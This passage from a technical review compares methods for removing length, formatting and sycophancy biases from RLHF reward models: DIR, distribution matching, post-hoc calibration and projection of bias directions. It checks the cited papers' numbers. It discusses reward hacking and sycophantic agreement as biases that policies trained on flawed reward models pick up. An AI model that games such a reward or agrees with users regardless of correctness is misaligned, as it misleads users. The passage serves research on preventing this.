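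Among the chosen answers in this example, 93% of the structured ones are the better answer in their pair, compared with 56% of the plain ones. A score that measured only quality would therefore correlate with structure, and the penalty would treat that correlation as bias. To cancel it, the quality output needs a weight on structure of

$$-1.39 \times (0.93 - 0.56) \approx -0.51$$

and the calculation for the rejected answers gives the same number. The format output learns +0.51, so the sum of the two outputs still fits the data perfectly and the training loss gives no warning. But the developer then discards the format output and keeps a model that ranks a structured answer below an equally good plain one. Balancing moved the weight to −0.64 in the same example.

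Zhang and colleagues' audit shows no sign of this effect. They measured a list win rate of 53.0%, whereas a weight of −0.51 would have pushed it far below 50%. Either formatting had little to do with quality in their data, or a coefficient of 0.2 was too weak to enforce zero correlation. Length is probably riskier because a longer answer often contains more information.

### A classifier for the bias

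A Pearson correlation measures only linear relationships. If a reward model favoured medium-length answers over both short and long ones, the correlation could be zero. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* replaces the correlation with mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are statistically independent. The aim of its method, DIR, is to maximise

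$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

where "preference" is the reward model's predicted winner and $b$ labels the bias in the pair, for example whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Maximising a lower bound on the first quantity amounts to minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second quantity is hard to calculate, so DIR estimates an upper bound on it with a small classifier.

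The classifier's input is $\Delta h$, the network's final internal state for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one, and its output is a probability $q(b \mid \Delta h)$ for each possible label. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimated bound is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

This compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label with how well the same prediction fits the labels of all pairs in the batch. Suppose that the chosen answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. If the classifier always gives the right label a probability of 90%, the estimate is about 1.10. If it can do no better than 50%, the estimate is 0. (The loss in the paper has the opposite sign, presumably a misprint, since minimising it would make the bias easier to detect.)

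In each batch, the classifier first takes one or more steps to improve its predictions while the reward model stays fixed. The reward model then takes a step to lower the Bradley–Terry loss plus $\lambda$ times the estimate, which makes the label harder to predict from $\Delta h$. The final score is a linear function of the internal state, so if $\Delta h$ contains no information about $b$, neither does the score difference. However, the estimate is reliable only if the classifier is good, and a two-layer classifier may miss information that the reward model still uses.

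DIR compares the two answers within each pair, so shifting all the scores for a prompt can't lower its penalty. But its length label is crude, because an extra 5 tokens counts the same as an extra 500.

### What DIR changed

The reduction in length bias was small. When the researchers trained on the second Skywork collection with $\lambda = 1$, the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell from 0.533 to 0.468. As explained earlier, the right target on this benchmark isn't zero.

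A stronger penalty had a much larger effect. With $\lambda = 10$, accuracy on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from about 48% to 64%. Accuracy fell from 89% to 75% on the easy comparisons and from 73.6% to 71.3% at equal style. (The 48% is doubtful, because the paper prints the same number for a rival method, and its overall score implies about 45.5%.) The researchers describe $\lambda = 10$ as overcorrection because accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply, and they recommend $\lambda = 1$. But even at 10, the model still did better on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones, so the RM-Bench results show no sign that it penalises elaborate answers. The DIR paper has no human judgements on counterfactual pairs, which could settle which setting is closer to people's preferences.

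DIR's win rates were 51.2% for bold text and 52.0% for lists, about as close to 50% as those of Zhang and colleagues' two-output model. Its average accuracy on the four RewardBench categories was 88.7%, three points higher than the two-output model's. Part of that difference may come from DIR's newer base model.

In the sycophancy test, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." into one answer in some of the training pairs and varied how often the phrase appeared in the chosen answer. They measured accuracy on test pairs with the phrase in the rejected answer. InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the network's whole internal representation without specifying a bias. The table shows percentage accuracy when 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase.

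| Phrase in the chosen answer | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| 50% of the time | 85.3 | 87.5 | 90.3 |
| 70% of the time | 79.7 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

A reward model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy in every row. Accuracy varies across the rows by 11 points for the ordinary model, 8 for InfoRM and 6 for DIR, so DIR removed a little under half of the phrase's influence. This is also an easy form of sycophancy, because the phrase is identical in every answer and a short program could find and delete it.

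Developers can give each bias its own classifier, but the penalties may interfere with each other. When 40% of the training pairs contained the phrase, penalising sycophancy alone raised accuracy on the altered test pairs from 82.6% to 88.6%. Adding a length penalty lowered it to 84.4%, erasing more than two-thirds of the gain. When 80% of the pairs contained the phrase, most of the gain remained with both penalties.

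PPO policies trained on the length-debiased reward model wrote shorter answers (679 tokens on average, compared with 754 for the original Llama 3.1 model). Their average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, but most of that gain came from one trivia test, on which the original model had scored only 33%. Without that test, the gain is 0.9 points. The length-controlled results on AlpacaEval are more convincing. The DIR policy won 19.7% of comparisons, compared with 13.2% for the best of the four policies trained with other reward models.

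The penalty can also be added directly to DPO. The DIR paper reports that, for a model with no earlier preference training, this raised the average score across nine benchmarks from 53.3% to 60.1%. But the individual scores listed in the paper for training with the penalty average 56.3%, so the gain was about 3 points instead of 7. Training a reward model with DIR took about a third longer than ordinary training and used little extra memory.

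### Matching whole distributions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter definition of an unbiased reward model. They call a model counterfactually invariant if changing only the spurious feature of an answer would not change its score. Training for this directly would require counterfactual pairs, which they consider very hard to obtain for length. They therefore enforce a condition they derive from invariance, that the score should be statistically independent of the feature.

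For length, they sort the answers into $M$ bins and compare the distributions of scores in every two bins. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \operatorname{MMD}\big(P_m, P_{m'}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between the averages of two distributions under any function from a chosen family. With a suitable family it is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it can detect differences in spread and shape that a correlation would miss. A second version of the method compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

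Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition for invariance, so a model can meet it and still be biased. For natural data, the condition may not even be necessary. Suppose careful writers get more facts right and also write more. A reward model that scored only factual accuracy would be invariant to length, since padding an answer wouldn't change its score, but it would still score long answers higher on average. The penalty would then push this unbiased model to score long answers lower.

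In the example where readers care only about quality, giving all structured and plain answers the same average score requires a weight of −0.72 on structure. Comparing structured with plain answers separately within the chosen and rejected groups changes the weight to −0.51, so this second version is safer but still overcorrects.

Requiring identical score distributions is more damaging than requiring equal averages. In the same example, 76% of structured answers are the better one in their pair, compared with 24% of plain answers. No adjustment for structure can make the two groups' score distributions match unless the weight on quality is also zero. In practice, the Bradley–Terry loss favours a non-zero weight on quality, so the outcome depends on $\lambda$.

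The DIR paper similarly argues that matching distributions can remove score differences between groups of answers that really differ. It didn't test Wang and colleagues' method because the code wasn't public. The same objection applies to DIR, which requires $\Delta h$ to be independent of whether the chosen answer has the feature. In the example, the chosen answer's lead in quality is larger on average when that answer is structured, so exact independence would again force the weight on quality to zero. Using differences within pairs solves the problem of comparing across prompts, but not this one.

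### Subtracting a length trend from finished scores

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can correct its scores instead. Post-hoc calibration estimates how the scores change with length over a large pool of answers and subtracts that trend. It requires only the scores and the lengths, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of anything that correlates with it.

A length trend fitted over the whole pool of answers can also reflect differences between prompts rather than differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose essay prompts get answers of about 800 tokens with an average score of 4, quick factual questions get answers of about 200 tokens with an average score of 1, and length has no effect on the score among answers to the same prompt. The trend over the pool is 3 points for 600 tokens, or 0.5 per 100 tokens. If the developer subtracts it, a 900-token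 essay scores one point less than an equally good 700-token one. The subtraction removes the correlation over the pool but gives the model a bias against longer answers that it didn't have before.

Fein and colleagues tested this on ranking many answers to one prompt, as best-of-n sampling requires. They sampled 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and calculated the correlation between score and length separately for each prompt. Their own method, described below, did better than a global calibration method by Huang and colleagues on both this correlation and the length-controlled win rate.

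### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues' method works on the network's internal state $h$ at the last token, just before the final layer turns it into a score. They collected states for correct answers to the same questions in a concise version and a padded version. The average state for the padded answers minus the average for the concise ones, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents padding. To correct an answer's score, they remove the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

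$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ they remove it completely. If the final layer has weight vector $u$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)(u\cdot p)$$

The product $p\cdot h$ measures how strongly the network represents the answer as padded, and $u\cdot p$ is the reward or penalty that the final layer gives to padding. If $u\cdot p$ is positive, the correction lowers the scores of padded answers relative to concise ones, and if it is negative, the correction raises them. The developer doesn't need to know beforehand whether the bias favours padding or penalises it.

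The audit described earlier included reward models with opposite biases, and the correction moved them in opposite directions. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model, which had favoured padding, and rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based Skywork model, which had penalised it. In the maths test, the correction narrowed the accuracy gap between padded and concise answers without reducing accuracy on the concise ones.

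This method also avoids the problem with quality and format, at least in principle. The direction comes from pairs in which both answers are correct, so a link between length and quality in ordinary data doesn't affect it. In the example where quality explains the whole imbalance, a model with the correct weights doesn't reward structure, so $u\cdot p$ is zero and the correction changes nothing. A correlation penalty would move the same model to −0.51.

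The strength $\alpha$ can be set to match human preferences. In the toy model, where the original weight is 0.64 and readers' slight preference for lists justifies a weight of 0.20, the right value is about 0.69. Fein and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ for length, which aims to make the reward independent of length. That may penalise padding too little, since people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit preferred the shorter answer about two-thirds of the time.

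In the best-of-n test, removing the direction reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 across five reward models, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of them. On maths questions with 64 sampled answers each, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correlations were small to begin with, so there was little bias to remove.

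Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that their corrections don't significantly harm the models. The measured loss of 0.8 points is more reassuring than their statistical test, which allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the best and fifth-best models on the leaderboard.

A bias direction computed from one kind of text may not transfer well to others. The direction from maths problems worked on RewardBench 2, but for the AlpacaEval test Fein and colleagues computed a new one from 293 separate AlpacaEval prompts. A smaller model may also spread a bias over several directions, so removing one would leave part of the bias in place.

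Their experiment on confidence shows that complete removal can destroy useful information. They added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether a reward model preferred high confidence on the questions it could answer correctly itself. They then removed the directions associated with the three levels. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based Skywork model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$. For the Llama-based Skywork model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at $\alpha = 1$ but stayed at 0.35 at $\alpha = 0.5$. A developer therefore has to tune the removal strength for each model, using a separate test set.

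The method failed on sycophancy. In Fein and colleagues' test with users' suggested answers, AllenAI's Llama-based model sided with the user in 58% of cases when the suggestion was wrong and 99.6% when it was right. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other losses. A single direction can represent whether an answer agrees with the user, but the right score depends on whether the user is correct.

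Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise text typical of particular language models. The correlation with the score averaged about 0.1 and was between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value for some language models. They think a linear correction can't remove this preference either, because it is entangled with the content of the answers and varies with the prompt.
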